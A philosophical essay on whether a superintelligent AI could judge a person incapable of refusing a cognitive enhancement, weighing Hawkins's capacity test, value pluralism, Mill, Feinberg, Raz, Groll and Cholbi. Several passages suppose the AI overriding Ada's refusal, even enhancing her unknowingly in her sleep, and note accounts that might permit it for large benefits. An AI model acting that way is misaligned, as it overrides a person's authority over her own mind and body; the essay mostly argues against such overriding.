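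The AI might also ask Ada to imagine that she had received the enhancement as a baby and to say whether she would now want it removed. If she says no, the reason could be a bias towards whatever she happens to have, or it could be attachment to her own mind, since the enhanced mind would then be the one she had grown up with. To tell which, the AI would need other evidence, such as whether Ada also clings to defaults she has no reason to care about, or whether she still refuses the enhancement after the AI has explained the bias to her.

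Even a proven bias might not be the kind of thought process that Pickering and his colleagues mean. They write of "non-normative" thinking, which could mean thinking that is unusual or thinking that falls short of a standard. Status quo bias is not unusual, since most of the students with mugs and chocolate bars seem to have had it. If the AI instead counts every departure from ideal reasoning, it will find one behind almost any human choice, and a finding of incompetence will depend on harm alone.

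### Hawkins's two requirements

Hawkins (2023), in *Affect, Values and Problems Assessing Decision-Making Capacity*, criticises Pickering and his colleagues for having no adequate limit on when harm may count, and no justification for one. This is a little harsh, since they do require an unusual thought process, though they don't say how unusual it must be. Hawkins supplies a limit by defining capacity as the ability to track one's own interests at least as well as most people can. On this account, anyone with that ability is free to act against those interests.

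Hawkins would keep the four abilities that American clinicians already test. A patient who has all four would still lack capacity for a decision if, and only if, she also met two requirements:

- There is good evidence that she is making a serious prudential mistake, which means choosing something much worse for her than an alternative she could easily have.
- She has a condition known to make people more likely than ordinary people to make prudential mistakes.

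To identify a serious mistake, specially trained assessors would consider how happy she is likely to be, whether she could engage with the people and projects that matter to her, and how much she would suffer. They would judge these from her own point of view over time, not by what they would want in her place. Her choice would stand unless several assessors agreed that it was a serious mistake.

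One of Hawkins's examples is Terence, a young man diagnosed with anorexia two years ago. He knows he is ill, dangerously thin and likely to die, but says he would rather die than put on weight. He passes the standard test and starves to death a few weeks later. Hawkins thinks Terence was making a serious mistake, because he still had a good chance of recovering fully and living many years that he would have found worth living. His anorexia also meets the second requirement if research confirms that people at his stage of the illness are unusually prone to such mistakes.

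A patient who has had severe anorexia for many years may meet only one of the requirements. Such patients rarely recover fully, and many report a poor quality of life, so it is not clear that refusing treatment would be a serious mistake for them. Hawkins would therefore count them as capable, even though they have the same diagnosis as Terence.

Donna, another of the examples, is an artist in her fifties with diabetes and many close friends. She recovered from depression after losing one leg, and seems ready to adapt to losing the other. Right after the second amputation, she refuses all treatment, including antibiotics, except comfort care. A psychiatrist learns that her husband has just told her he is leaving. She passes the standard test, develops an infection and dies. Donna may not fit any psychiatric diagnosis, but Hawkins argues that some people who have just had life-changing news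 are temporarily unable to think or care about their likely future. That inability could count as a condition, provided that the people who have it share more than a tendency to make bad decisions.

Toomey, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *The True Self and Decision-Making Capacity*, sympathetically interpret the proposal in terms of a person's "true self". On this reading, Terence's wish to be thin whatever the consequences, or Donna's wish to die, may not really express who they are. That may explain why many people find Hawkins's verdicts attractive, but it would not help the AI much with Ada, whose wish to keep the mind she has could easily be part of her true self.

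A serious objection to Hawkins's proposal is that it in effect combines an outcome test with a status test. One requirement concerns the outcome of a choice, and the other concerns the group to which the chooser belongs. Hawkins grants that each requirement would be objectionable alone, but argues that each limits the other. However, a person can meet both even if her condition had nothing to do with her choice. For example, a patient who has just had terrible news might refuse antibiotics because of a conviction she has held for thirty years.

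Suppose 10 in 100 ordinary people make a serious mistake about some treatment, and 15 in 100 people with a certain condition do. If the condition only adds mistakes, 10 of those 15 people would have made the mistake anyway, so the condition explains only a third of the cases. It would have to more than double the rate of mistakes to be the more likely explanation for any one of them. It is therefore not enough to show that people with the condition are more likely than ordinary people to make the mistake. An assessor should also look for signs that the condition affected this decision, such as Donna's sudden change of mind after her husband's visit. English law already has a similar requirement, that a person's impairment must be the cause of her inability to decide.

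### Comparing Ada with ordinary people

An AI that is nearly certain could easily meet the requirement of good evidence that Ada is making a serious mistake, if it has measured her welfare from her own point of view. Whether her later approval would be a good measure of that is a separate question. Hawkins also describes serious mistakes as irrevocable, so the AI's case is weaker if Ada can accept the offer next year, although she could not get back the lost year.

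The AI would then have to show that Ada has a condition that makes her worse than ordinary people at looking after her interests. Being unenhanced does not qualify, because ordinary people are unenhanced too. Status quo bias does not qualify either, if she has no more of it than most people. The AI could not simply define a condition called "resistance to enhancement" by the refusals, because Hawkins requires the members of a group to share other clinical or situational features. So Ada keeps her capacity even if the AI is 99.9% sure she is wrong.

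In a recorded lecture on the same proposal, Hawkins makes another point in Ada's favour. We normally judge how well people make decisions by whether they knew what they reasonably ought to have known and used it well. A manager who handles a dispute sensibly has not managed badly just because she lacked a fact she had no way of knowing. By this standard, much of what looks like a mistake to the AI would not count against Ada's decision-making.

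People who do have a relevant condition would be much less secure. Human assessors can seldom show that somebody is making a serious mistake, so Hawkins expects the proposal to affect only a handful of cases. A superintelligent assessor might find many such mistakes, in people's marriages, careers and diets. Suppose human assessors could find good evidence of a serious mistake in 1% of a person's important decisions, and the AI could find it in 20%. Someone with a listed condition could then lose control of one important decision in five instead of one in a hundred, although her condition was no worse than before. Her freedom would depend more on her diagnosis as the AI's knowledge grew.

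Hawkins wants several assessors to justify their conclusions to one another, so that one person's prejudice cannot decide the outcome. Three copies of the same AI would probably agree at once and share any mistake, so at least some of the assessors would have to be people or AIs with a different origin.

Ada's protection could also disappear if most other people accepted the enhancement. The ordinary person would then be enhanced, and research might well show that unenhanced people made serious mistakes more often. Being unenhanced could then become a condition in Hawkins's sense, much as in Wikler's argument about a cleverer majority. If the AI was still nearly certain that refusing was a serious mistake, Ada would meet both requirements and could lose the right to refuse without any change in her own mind.

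A defender of the proposal could prevent this by fixing the comparison at the ability of ordinary adults today. Hawkins argues that society already treats that ability as good enough for people to run their own lives, and an unenhanced person would still have it. The AI would then have to show that Ada's decision had become too complicated for her, not just that most people had become better at making it.

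## Value pluralism and what counts as harm to the chooser

When the AI tells Ada it is 99% sure that refusing would harm her, it makes two claims. One is a forecast of what her life would be like with and without the enhancement. The other is an evaluation, that the enhanced life would be better for her. A superintelligent AI could be almost certain of the forecast but have much less reason to be certain of the evaluation.

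Suppose Ada teaches music and runs a choir with friends she has known since she was twenty. The AI forecasts that with the enhancement she would retrain as a biologist, make several important discoveries and be slightly happier on an average day. She would also lose interest in the choir, find her old friends slow and see much less of them. Without the enhancement she would keep teaching music and running the choir with her friends, and would stay fairly happy, but she would make no discoveries. Ada and the AI could agree on all of this and still disagree about which life is better for her.

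As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) explains, biomedical enhancements improve particular capacities, not whole persons, and a gain for one purpose is often a loss for another. For example, faster reflexes might help a military pilot in combat but make an airline pilot more prone to error.

### One forecast, several verdicts

Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that its experiences are pleasant. A hedonist would advise Ada to accept, because she would be in better spirits.

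Desire theorists think a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, this view is appealing because the ends by which we judge someone's life should not be completely alien to her own. Ada most wants to keep the choir and her friends, so a desire theorist who goes by her present wishes would advise her to refuse, while one who goes by the wishes she would have as a biologist would probably advise her to accept.

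Others think some things, such as knowledge, achievement and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. The enhanced life has more knowledge and less friendship, so these theorists would have to decide how much each is worth. They might also disagree about the value of its achievements. Some critics of enhancement think a marathon runner who gains endurance from a drug misses part of what makes finishing the race valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this would show only that people value the two kinds of achievement differently, not that the unenhanced kind is better overall.

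This disagreement limits how sure the AI can be that refusing harms Ada. Suppose it is 99% sure of its forecast but only 70% sure that the correct theory of well-being favours the enhanced life. If refusing is harmless when the forecast is wrong, the AI should be about 69% sure that refusing harms her (0.99 × 0.70), and perfect forecasting would raise that only to 70%.

The AI might answer that its 99% confidence already allows for doubts about well-being. It would then need to be nearly certain of its evaluation too, and a long record of correct forecasts would not justify that certainty.

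Theories of harm cause a similar difficulty. Schantz and Fox apply four of them to C, who was almost certain to die without the dialysis she refused. Feinberg holds that a person is harmed if she ends up worse off than she would otherwise have been, and Judith Jarvis Thomson holds that she is harmed if something prevents her from being in a better state. On either view, refusing dialysis could have harmed C. Seana Shiffrin connects harm with a mismatch between a person's condition and her will, so C may not have been harmed, because she willed what happened to her. James Woodward connects harm with violated rights and unmet obligations, so forcing dialysis on C might have harmed her, and so might letting her die.

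The AI could avoid this dispute by dropping the word "harm" and claiming only that Ada would be worse off. But it would still need a theory of well-being to support that claim.

### Lives that nobody can rank

Even if the AI has worked out the correct theory of well-being, value pluralists would doubt that it can rank every pair of lives. They think there are several basic goods with no single correct ranking, so well-informed people may reasonably rank them differently.

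Joseph Raz gave the example of someone who could have a successful career either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they do not seem exactly equal either. Raz calls such options incommensurable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. (Some philosophers use the word more loosely.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the usual argument for this, which relies on a small improvement to one option. In Ada's case it would run as follows:

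1. The enhanced life is neither better nor worse for Ada than the ordinary one.
2. The enhanced life with a slightly larger pension is better than the enhanced life without it.
3. The enhanced life with the larger pension is still not better than the ordinary one.

If the two lives had been exactly equal, the larger pension would have made the life that included it better than the other. It does not, so the lives were not equal. Since neither was better before the pension was increased, they are incommensurable.

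Ruth Chang accepts that such options are neither better, worse nor equal, but thinks they can still be compared. She says they may be "on a par", which she describes in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* as a fourth relation alongside those three. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. We can compare Mozart with the last sculptor. Chang thinks that one small step along the line could not make a comparison impossible, so we must also be able to compare Mozart with Michelangelo. Other philosophers have disputed this argument.

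The small-improvement argument also has critics, and one of their objections would help the AI's case. Suppose you are holding two sealed parcels and can't tell which is heavier. If someone sticks a stamp on one, you still can't tell, although one parcel was heavier all along. Ada's uncertainty about the two lives might be like this, in which case premise 1 or premise 3 is false and she doesn't know it. A superintelligent AI might be able to tell which life is better.

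Other critics think the trouble comes from vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs does not settle it. "Better for Ada" may have borderline cases too, and if so, more facts about the two lives would not settle them. Derek Parfit thought that neither vague words nor missing information explains why some comparisons are imprecise. He said the imprecision is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts".

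So the AI's greater knowledge would settle the comparison only if Ada finds it hard because there is something she doesn't know. Even then, the AI would need to know both what will happen in each life and how much friendship a scientific discovery is worth, and it would have to give Ada an argument for its answer.

If the two lives are on a par, refusing does not leave Ada worse off, so premise 1 of the argument for incapacity is false even though the forecast is correct. Premise 2 is also doubtful. Wlodek Rabinowicz has proposed that one option is better than another if we are rationally required to prefer it, and that two options are on a par if we may rationally prefer either. On this account, people who reason soundly and believe the same forecast could still make different choices about the enhancement. This is how many of the refusers in the earlier calculation with differing values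 could have reasoned soundly.

Parity does not protect every refusal, though. If the enhancement also brought Ada enough other benefits, such as another century of good health and the chance to keep her friends, the enhanced life would be clearly better, however much she loves the choir. Her appeal to parity therefore becomes weaker as the AI can truthfully promise her more.

### Whether she would later be glad

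The AI might try to avoid these disputes by relying on Ada's own judgment. It could predict that, ten years after accepting, she would be glad she did. Hawkins similarly uses a person's own point of view over time to help identify serious mistakes.

People constantly choose things because they expect to be glad later that they did, and often they are right to. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, gives the example of staying in to work on a paper instead of going to the cinema, because she knows she will be pleased tomorrow. But she also imagines a girl of fourteen who is thinking of having a baby. If the girl has one, she will love the child and reasonably be glad that it exists, but she should still wait. Her later gladness would be reasonable because of her love for a particular child, and she doesn't have that love yet.

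Harman concludes that a preference can be reasonable afterwards without having been reasonable beforehand, even if the later self is just as well informed. In another of her examples, which is closer to Ada's, someone who likes challenging authority and doesn't mind being a bit lazy considers joining the army reserves. She knows that the army would make her tougher and more respectful, and that she would come to value these changes. Harman thinks this is no reason to join.

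Enhancement could change Ada's values in the same way. As a biologist she might regard the choir as a pleasant waste of time and be glad she gave it up. If she refuses enhancement, she may be equally glad to have kept it. In *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein argue that letting people judge their own choices gives no single answer when they would be happy either way, although measures of welfare might still provide one. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2022) describes a related problem for governments, which is that people steered towards a choice that changes their values may approve of the steering afterwards only because of that change.

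If Ada refuses and is happy ten years later, that alone does not show that she chose well either. In Harman's example, a fourteen-year-old girl would be glad whether she had a baby now or waited, but Harman thinks having one now would be unreasonable because waiting would make her life go so much better.

The AI would have a better argument if it could predict that Ada would be glad after accepting and would regret refusing. Harman's examples do not refute that inference, though she thinks they give some reason to worry about it. The AI should also ask why Ada would regret refusing. If an unenhanced Ada would regret it because she could not learn a difficult Bach score in time, the AI would be appealing to something she already cares about.

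Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person what something is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and also changes her core preferences, goals or way of seeing the world. Paul's main example is becoming a parent. The enhancement could also be transformative. Ada would then have to choose without knowing what it is like to have such a mind, or whether to go by her present values or her future ones.

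Some philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little people can know in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports one reply, in which everybody who looks inside a mystery box has a good experience but cannot describe it, and looking seems perfectly rational. Paul answers that people making such personal decisions want to rely on their own valuation of the experience, not on other people's. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that a woman can rationally rely on what others say about the value of motherhood. She also considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are glad their children exist. Enhanced people might be unreliable for a similar reason, so Ada would learn more by asking how often they see their old friends than whether they are glad they were enhanced.

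Paul's argument does not favour refusing, since Ada would know no more about the enhanced life if she said yes. Nor does it suggest that she lacks capacity. If people had to know what a transformative experience was like before they could decide about it, nobody could decide to have a first child.

Richard Pettigrew has proposed combining the values a person holds at different times, giving each some weight. Suppose that Ada now and an enhanced Ada would score the two lives out of ten like this:

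| Whose values | Ordinary life | Enhanced life |
|---|---|---|
| Ada now | 8 | 5 |
| Ada after enhancement | 3 | 9 |

The enhanced life has the higher total only if the enhanced Ada's values get more than a third of the weight. The AI cannot learn from any forecast which weight is right. Paul objects that this method treats Ada's future self as another person.

*Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, by contrast, holds that what matters is how someone feels about a life while she is leading it, and that how she would have felt about a life she never led is irrelevant. On this view, the AI should compare the 8 that Ada gives her ordinary life with the 9 that the enhanced Ada gives hers, and the enhancement comes out slightly ahead. But this comparison works only if a point means the same to both of them, and the enhanced Ada might simply score more generously.

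Ada may also doubt that the enhanced woman's happiness would be hers in the way that matters. Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears that it will change him. He asks his wife to think of him as no longer existing if he ever loses his ideals. Ada would still be legally the same person after the enhancement, but she might care less about the enhanced woman's future than about her own. This attitude would be unusual if the enhancement only improved her memory, but much more natural if she would lose everything she now lives for.

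### Asking a fully informed Ada

The AI could instead imagine an Ada who knows everything relevant, and ask what she would want the actual Ada to want. Peter Railton defined a person's good in roughly this way. This approach avoids the obvious mistakes that come from going by what people want now. For example, someone who wants to drink a glass of bleach because she thinks it is water would not want to drink it if she knew what it was. The approach also seems to judge Ada by her own standards instead of the AI's.

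Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this kind of approach is unworkable because some lives can be judged only by living them, and living one may leave a person unable to judge another fairly. An adviser who had lived every life might also conclude that the actual Ada is so limited that she would be better off dead, much as we might view our own lives after severe brain damage. That judgment would reflect how much the adviser would lose by becoming her, and not necessarily how good Ada's life is.

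Connie Rosati raised a related objection, which Norlin (1995) summarises in a review. An adviser adaptable enough to appreciate very different lives from the inside might have no settled personality on which to base a preference among them. Ada might also not care about the things her adviser cares about. Norlin replies that Rosati has not shown that such an adviser is impossible. He adds that her arguments do not affect theories that require only as much information as the person herself could take in.

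Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes an adviser who has a religious conversion that the evidence permits but does not require. She now wants her actual self to convert too, but her actual self would be unreasonable to do so merely on her advice. Shemmer therefore requires that the adviser be able to justify her advice, at least in principle, to the actual person or to someone that person has good reason to trust. If a fully informed Ada came to love abstract thought more than singing, and reason permitted either preference, she might have no argument that should persuade the Ada who runs the choir.

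An AI could use imagined advisers to estimate what is good for Ada without treating their opinion as the definition of it. In an article on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author suggest letting many versions of a person, developed in different ways, vote and bargain over what she should do. They think this avoids several of Sobel's objections, since no single adviser has to live every life. They think it may not avoid his objection about being better off dead, and a group of enhanced Adas might still look down on the ordinary one.

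### Refusals that knowingly give something up

Ada could agree with the AI about everything, including that the enhanced life would be better for her, and still refuse the treatment for someone else's sake. Suppose there is only enough for half the town, and she wants a younger colleague to have hers. Premise 1 is true, but her refusal doesn't show that her reasoning is faulty. People donate kidneys to strangers and leave good jobs to look after their parents, often after careful thought.

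According to some desire theories, whatever Ada wants most is best for her, so giving up her place is best for her and she has sacrificed nothing. That seems wrong, since she knows what she is losing. A desire theorist can avoid the problem by counting only her desires about her own life, but then has to admit that she may have good reason to do something that is worse for her.

Religious people may refuse for their own benefit or out of duty. One believer refuses because she expects God to reward her, so she thinks refusing is better for her in the long run. The AI may dispute that prediction. Another believer thinks her mind is a gift she has no right to alter, and expects no reward for leaving it alone. The AI can't answer her by describing more benefits, because she has never claimed that refusing is good for her.

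Such refusals can still rest on factual mistakes. If the town has plenty of the treatment, the AI should tell Ada, and she will probably accept. If she keeps refusing for her colleague's sake even though he has already had his dose, something is odd about her reasoning. The AI could discover that by asking for her reasons, without assuming that a sound reasoner always does what is best for herself.

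### When every value favours accepting

Pluralism is much less help to someone whose choice is worse by every value she holds. In a different version of Ada's case, the enhancement improves only her memory and leaves her tastes and temperament as they were. It is free, painless and in good supply, and she can stop at any time with no lasting effect. Ada believes all this. She wants to learn scores faster, remember what her friends tell her and have more free evenings, and the enhancement would help with all three. She still refuses it, although she has no religious objection, isn't afraid, places no special value on forgetting and doesn't mind that the idea came from an AI.

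The AI does not need to decide how much friendship is worth compared with music, because Ada would have more of both. Even if a life can improve in every respect and still become worse overall because the improvements upset a good balance, nothing suggests that would happen here. Refusing leaves Ada worse off by her own standards, and premise 1 is true.

Ada may have some other value she hasn't mentioned, and the AI should ask. But a pluralist can't infer such a value from her refusal alone. If every refusal proved a hidden value, nobody could ever make a choice that was bad for them. That inference would be as circular as inferring faulty reasoning from every refusal. The AI would be justified in concluding that Ada is choosing badly and that something has probably gone wrong in how she decided, but it still would not have shown that she was unable to decide better.

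In the original case, the AI could reply that it does not need to know Ada's exact values either. It could check whether the enhanced life comes out ahead on every reasonable set of values. Suppose it scores that life 6 points higher for understanding and 2 points lower for friendship. If *w* is the share of weight that a person gives to understanding, and the rest goes to friendship, the enhanced life is better for her when:

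6*w* > 2(1 − *w*)

Accepting is better whenever *w*, the weight given to understanding, is above 25%. If reasonable people set *w* between 30% and 80%, the AI can be nearly certain that accepting is better without taking sides among them.

Pluralists should accept this rejoinder where it applies. On Rabinowicz's account, an option is better if every reasonable preference favours it. But the AI must find the range of reasonable values without excluding people because they refuse, and it must include everything that matters to them. Suppose Ada cares about keeping the mind she has, and the enhanced life scores 8 points lower on that. If she gives 30% of the weight to understanding, 30% to friendship and 40% to keeping her mind, the enhanced life scores 2 points lower overall.

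The AI also needs to be right about Ada, not just about most people. Suppose one person in a hundred has values that make refusing the better choice, and these people are fifty times as likely to refuse as everyone else. Then about a third of those who refuse would be right to do so by their own values. The AI could reduce its uncertainty about Ada by finding out what she has given up in the past to keep her friends, her choir and her way of thinking.

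## The chooser's authority over their own life

Suppose the AI is right that the enhancement would make Ada's life much better, by her own standards as well as the AI's, and that refusing it is a mistake. She may still be entitled to refuse. A value pluralist disputes the AI's judgment of what is good for Ada, but someone who defends her authority can accept that judgment and deny that it gives the AI the right to decide for her.

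### Mill's two arguments

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody may force a mature adult to do something merely for that adult's own good. He gave several reasons, one of which loses much more force than another when the assessor is far better informed than the chooser.

One argument for letting people decide for themselves is that they know their own interests best. Mill thought that the most ordinary person knows far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can, and that when the public interferes in private conduct, it will probably interfere wrongly. Because this argument depends on who is more likely to be right, it works well against a Victorian magistrate but favours interference by an AI that is right 99% of the time. It still gives a reason to oppose a law letting AIs overrule people, since the law would also empower AIs less accurate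 or honest than Ada's. But that reason would no longer hold if people could reliably tell good assessors from bad ones.

Mill's other argument is that choosing one's own way of life matters in itself. He thought that if a person has a tolerable amount of common sense and experience, his own way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", even if another way would be better in itself. Mill admitted that someone might be guided along a good path without ever using his own judgment, but asked what such a person would be worth as a human being. His argument already allows for a guide who is always right, so the AI's accuracy does not refute it.

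The AI could still try to outweigh the value Mill places on individuality. He called it one of the elements of well-being, and said that he ultimately appealed to utility. If choosing for herself helps make Ada's life go well, the AI can count it along with everything else that does. Making this choice herself might be worth 5 units to her, and the enhancement 50. To justify giving Ada the last word, her defenders need to show that her authority is not just one part of what makes her life go well.

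### Knowing best and being in charge

Feinberg tried to do this with the idea of personal sovereignty. He compared a person's control over her own life to a nation's control over its territory. Even if the Swiss could run Italy's railways better than the Italians do, they would not be entitled to take them over. Feinberg thought that when a capable person's right to decide about her own life conflicts with her good, the right takes precedence. He also thought that once people are competent enough to govern themselves, further ability gives them no further sovereignty, so a brilliant surgeon has no more right to refuse an operation than her least able competent patient.

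The analogy illustrates the claim but doesn't prove it, and a hard paternalist will ask why people should be like nations. The philosopher David Estlund gives a more direct argument in *Democratic Authority* (2007). He uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for inferring that someone should be in charge because she knows what should be done. He asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even a doctor's right to treat people, he says, comes mainly from their consent and not from her expertise.

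Most people accept in ordinary life that being a better judge of someone's choice does not entitle you to make it for them. In *Identity Threat*, a short essay on paternalism, Tina is better than Ursula at choosing where Ursula should study. Ursula may admit this and still resent Tina's interference, because Tina's better judgment does not entitle her to direct Ursula's education.

The economist Bryan Caplan and Estlund debated whether economists should have more political power than other voters. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund allowed that some people can be legitimate bosses, though not simply because they know best. Caplan disagreed, replying in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a much better reason than "because there are more of us".

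Caplan has a point about politics, where somebody has to be in charge. A country can have only one tax code, so if the economists don't decide it, other people will, and they will also impose their views on everyone else. But no one other than Ada has to be in charge of her. If the AI leaves her alone, control of her mind doesn't pass to someone less competent.

Part of Estlund's argument also becomes weaker against a superintelligent AI. He holds that expertise does not entitle people to rule if some reasonable people could doubt that they have it. This objection would not apply to an AI whose record was so good that no reasonable person could doubt its expertise, but his point about consent still would. Estlund thinks that people can sometimes come under an authority without agreeing to it, if it would have been wrong of them to refuse. For example, if you have helped me a great deal lately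 and need my help to clean your garage, I may have to follow your instructions there even if I selfishly say no. But he does not extend this to people's bodies or property. Even if I am wrong to refuse you my car, you may not take it. So even if Ada had a duty to accept the enhancement, perhaps because her children would benefit, the AI would not be entitled to alter her brain without her consent.

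Joseph Raz connected expertise and authority more closely. On his account, which Raz (2006), in *The Problem of Authority*, revised and defended, an authority is legitimate only if it meets two main conditions:

- People would act better on the reasons they already have if they tried to follow its instructions than if they didn't.
- The matter is one on which it is better to act on the right reasons than to decide for oneself.

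A diabetic who follows her doctor's instructions about insulin probably meets both conditions. She will get the dose right more often, and it hardly matters that she did not work it out herself. A man who lets a matchmaking service choose his wife may end up with a better marriage than he would have found alone, but many people would say he ought to make that choice himself.

The AI could easily meet the first condition with Ada, so the dispute is about the second. Her decision is more like choosing a wife than choosing a dose, particularly if the enhancement would change what she cares about. But Raz's second condition is comparative, so it depends partly on how much she could lose by deciding wrongly. It may be better for Ada to decide for herself if she risks losing a slightly happier life, and worse if she risks losing fifty years of good health. Raz therefore gives her less protection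 than Feinberg does. However, his conditions concern when she should follow instructions, and treating her by force would need further justification.

### How a person's will can settle a question

Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, explains more exactly what it means for a decision to belong to someone by comparing two patients. Bob has had a stroke and needs minor surgery to fit a feeding tube, or he won't get enough nutrition to survive. He understands this and refuses because he doesn't think the surgery is worth the risk. Carl needs the same tube and also refuses, but he is confused about where he is, has conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor and lacks capacity.

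Suppose neither man has the operation. Bob's doctor and the person deciding for Carl might both explain this by saying, "He doesn't want it," but they would mean different things. Carl's wishes count because they affect what is good for him. Operating on a terrified man might do him more harm than the tube would do him good. Groll calls Carl's will "substantially decisive" if it tips the balance in this way. Bob's will is "structurally decisive", which means that it takes the question of what is good for Bob out of the doctor's deliberation. The choice is his, so she doesn't have to weigh his refusal against the benefits of the tube.

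Groll then imagines a doctor who gets this wrong while doing exactly what Bob asks. She weighs his wishes against everything else, concludes that on balance he is better off without surgery, and tells him that she has decided not to operate. Bob could fairly protest, "It was not your decision to make!"

An AI could make the same mistake with Ada. It might leave her alone only because forced enhancement would distress her more than it would benefit her. That reason would disappear as soon as the AI found a way to enhance her painlessly in her sleep.

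Groll also explains how the AI can be certain that Ada is wrong and still have to obey her. The force of a claim depends on how likely it is to be true, while the force of a demand can depend on who has the right to make it. This is why it makes sense to say, "I know that what you demand will do no good, but your demand gives me a reason to comply," but not, "I know your claim is false, but the fact that you made it gives me a reason to believe it." The AI's better evidence about Ada's welfare counts against her claim that the enhancement would not help her, but it does not remove the AI's reason to comply when she says, "Don't do it."

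If the AI is right about Ada's welfare, it is harder to say why ignoring her would wrong her. Groll considers the answer that people with intact wills simply have a right to the final say about their own good. He finds this natural in medicine but doubts that it explains every case. Eleanor, who owns a company, bans trans fats from the canteen for her employees' own good, although they all object. Zella introduces the same ban because her employees ask for it and she agrees that it would be good for them. Neither owner thinks she needs her employees' permission, but only Eleanor seems to do wrong. Groll suggests that this is because she acts partly on the belief that her employees, who are able to judge well, will fail to do so.

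The AI would be in Eleanor's position, since its reason for overriding Ada would be its belief that she is judging badly. Groll admits that such a belief is often justified, and he leaves it as a hard question why acting on it would be wrong even then.

*Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (Cholbi 2016) tries to answer that question using three powers drawn from Mill's description of someone who chooses his own plan of life. These are the powers to recognise ends as worth considering, to choose among them, and to carry out our choices. A paternalist takes over one of these powers and exercises it for us. Cholbi's example is a recovered alcoholic who lies to keep her adult son from drinking. She might hide the existence of alcohol from him so that drinking never occurs to him as an option. She might exaggerate its dangers so that he decides against it. Or, if he has already decided not to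 drink, she might conceal a friend's invitation to the pub.

Cholbi thinks hiding alcohol altogether is the worst of these and concealing the invitation the least bad. The mother only helps her son do what he has already decided to do when she conceals the invitation, although she still doesn't trust him to manage it. Hiding alcohol lets her decide which lives he can consider.

On this scale, forcing the enhancement on the Ada who runs a choir would be a very serious wrong, because the AI would be changing what she finds worth doing as well as how she goes about it. Forcing the memory-only version on the Ada who wants everything it offers but still refuses it would be a lesser wrong, because the AI would share her ends and doubt only her choice of means. Cholbi does not think that paternalism is always wrong all things considered, so a large enough benefit might justify even the more serious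 interference. His account raises the benefit required, but unlike Feinberg's, it does not rule out overriding Ada's decision.

Cholbi also considers why anyone should trust another person's rational powers when the evidence shows that those powers are unreliable. He replies that people can use these powers badly, so respecting the powers must include respecting some bad uses of them. Someone who respected your judgment only when it matched hers would be respecting her own. This seems right as an account of respect, but a paternalist could accept it and still say that fifty years of Ada's health matter more than respect.

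### Treating a refusal as a symptom

The argument from near-certain harm also involves a way of interpreting what Ada says. When she says that she wants to keep the mind she has, the AI can ask whether that is a good reason or what made her say it. If it asks only what made her say it, it treats her words as a symptom and never considers whether her reason is good.

P. F. Strawson described this difference in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). We usually treat other people as participants, whom we argue with, thank and resent. We can also take what he called the objective attitude, and see a person as someone to manage, treat or cure. Strawson observed that if our attitude to someone is wholly objective, we can talk and even negotiate with him, but we cannot reason with him. In *Disagreement and Alienation* (2023), Berislav Marušić and Stephen White apply a similar idea to disputes. They argue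 that people who think something through together are answerable to one another, so treating the other person's disagreement only as evidence is a kind of estrangement.

It is infuriating to make a serious complaint and be told "You're just tired," even if it is true, because the speaker has explained why you complained without responding to what you said.

Strawson thought the objective attitude was often appropriate towards people who are severely deluded, and that we sometimes adopt it towards ordinary people out of curiosity or for relief from the strain of dealing with them. A doctor who assesses capacity has to adopt it to some extent, since she is checking whether the patient's mind is working, but she can still take his reasons seriously. Psychiatrists examined C, the woman who refused dialysis, for signs of disorder, but the judge also considered what she had said about her life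 and whether it made sense as a reason for refusing.

The AI could do the same with Ada, and show this by saying what would change its mind. It is reasoning with her if a good reason for refusing would make it withdraw its doubts, but only examining her if it would take every reason she gave as a further sign of bias. This objection gives the AI a reason to answer Ada before it diagnoses her, but it does not show that the diagnosis is false, because her refusal might really be a symptom.

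### Whether the reply is circular

All these defences of authority apply to people with capacity. Mill's adult has mature faculties, Feinberg's sovereign is competent, and Bob, unlike Carl, has capacity. The AI could therefore accept all these defences and still say that they don't apply to Ada because she lacks capacity.

Hawkins, in *Considering the Welfare Impact of a Choice When Assessing Decision-Making Capacity*, makes a similar point about the common claim that assessors must ignore the outcome of a choice because considering it would be paternalistic. Interference is objectionably paternalistic only if the person is competent. To reject a test of capacity on this ground, we would already have to know that it wrongly counts some competent people as incompetent, but the test is supposed to establish who is competent. Similarly, Ada cannot prove that she has capacity by appealing to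 an authority that depends on having it.

The objection is correct, but it doesn't leave the AI free to draw the line between capacity and incapacity anywhere. Hawkins also holds that people must be free to make mistakes, so sometimes choosing badly cannot be what makes a person lack capacity. One of Hawkins's examples is Edgar, a man in his seventies who has a few months to live and a tumour that has paralysed his legs. More than anything, he wants to go home and avoid dying in intensive care. After a quarrel with his son, who thinks him weak, he impulsively agrees to an operation that he will probably not survive. Hawkins considers this unwise but thinks Edgar had the capacity to do it. Groll similarly notes that a defective will cannot just be a tendency to make poor choices, since Bob would then be no different from Carl.

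So we can use the idea of authority to rule out some tests of capacity, but not to determine who passes the others. If Ada had capacity only when the AI agreed with her, she would have no authority when they disagreed, which is when she needs it. Similarly, a country is not sovereign if its laws take effect only with a foreign power's approval.

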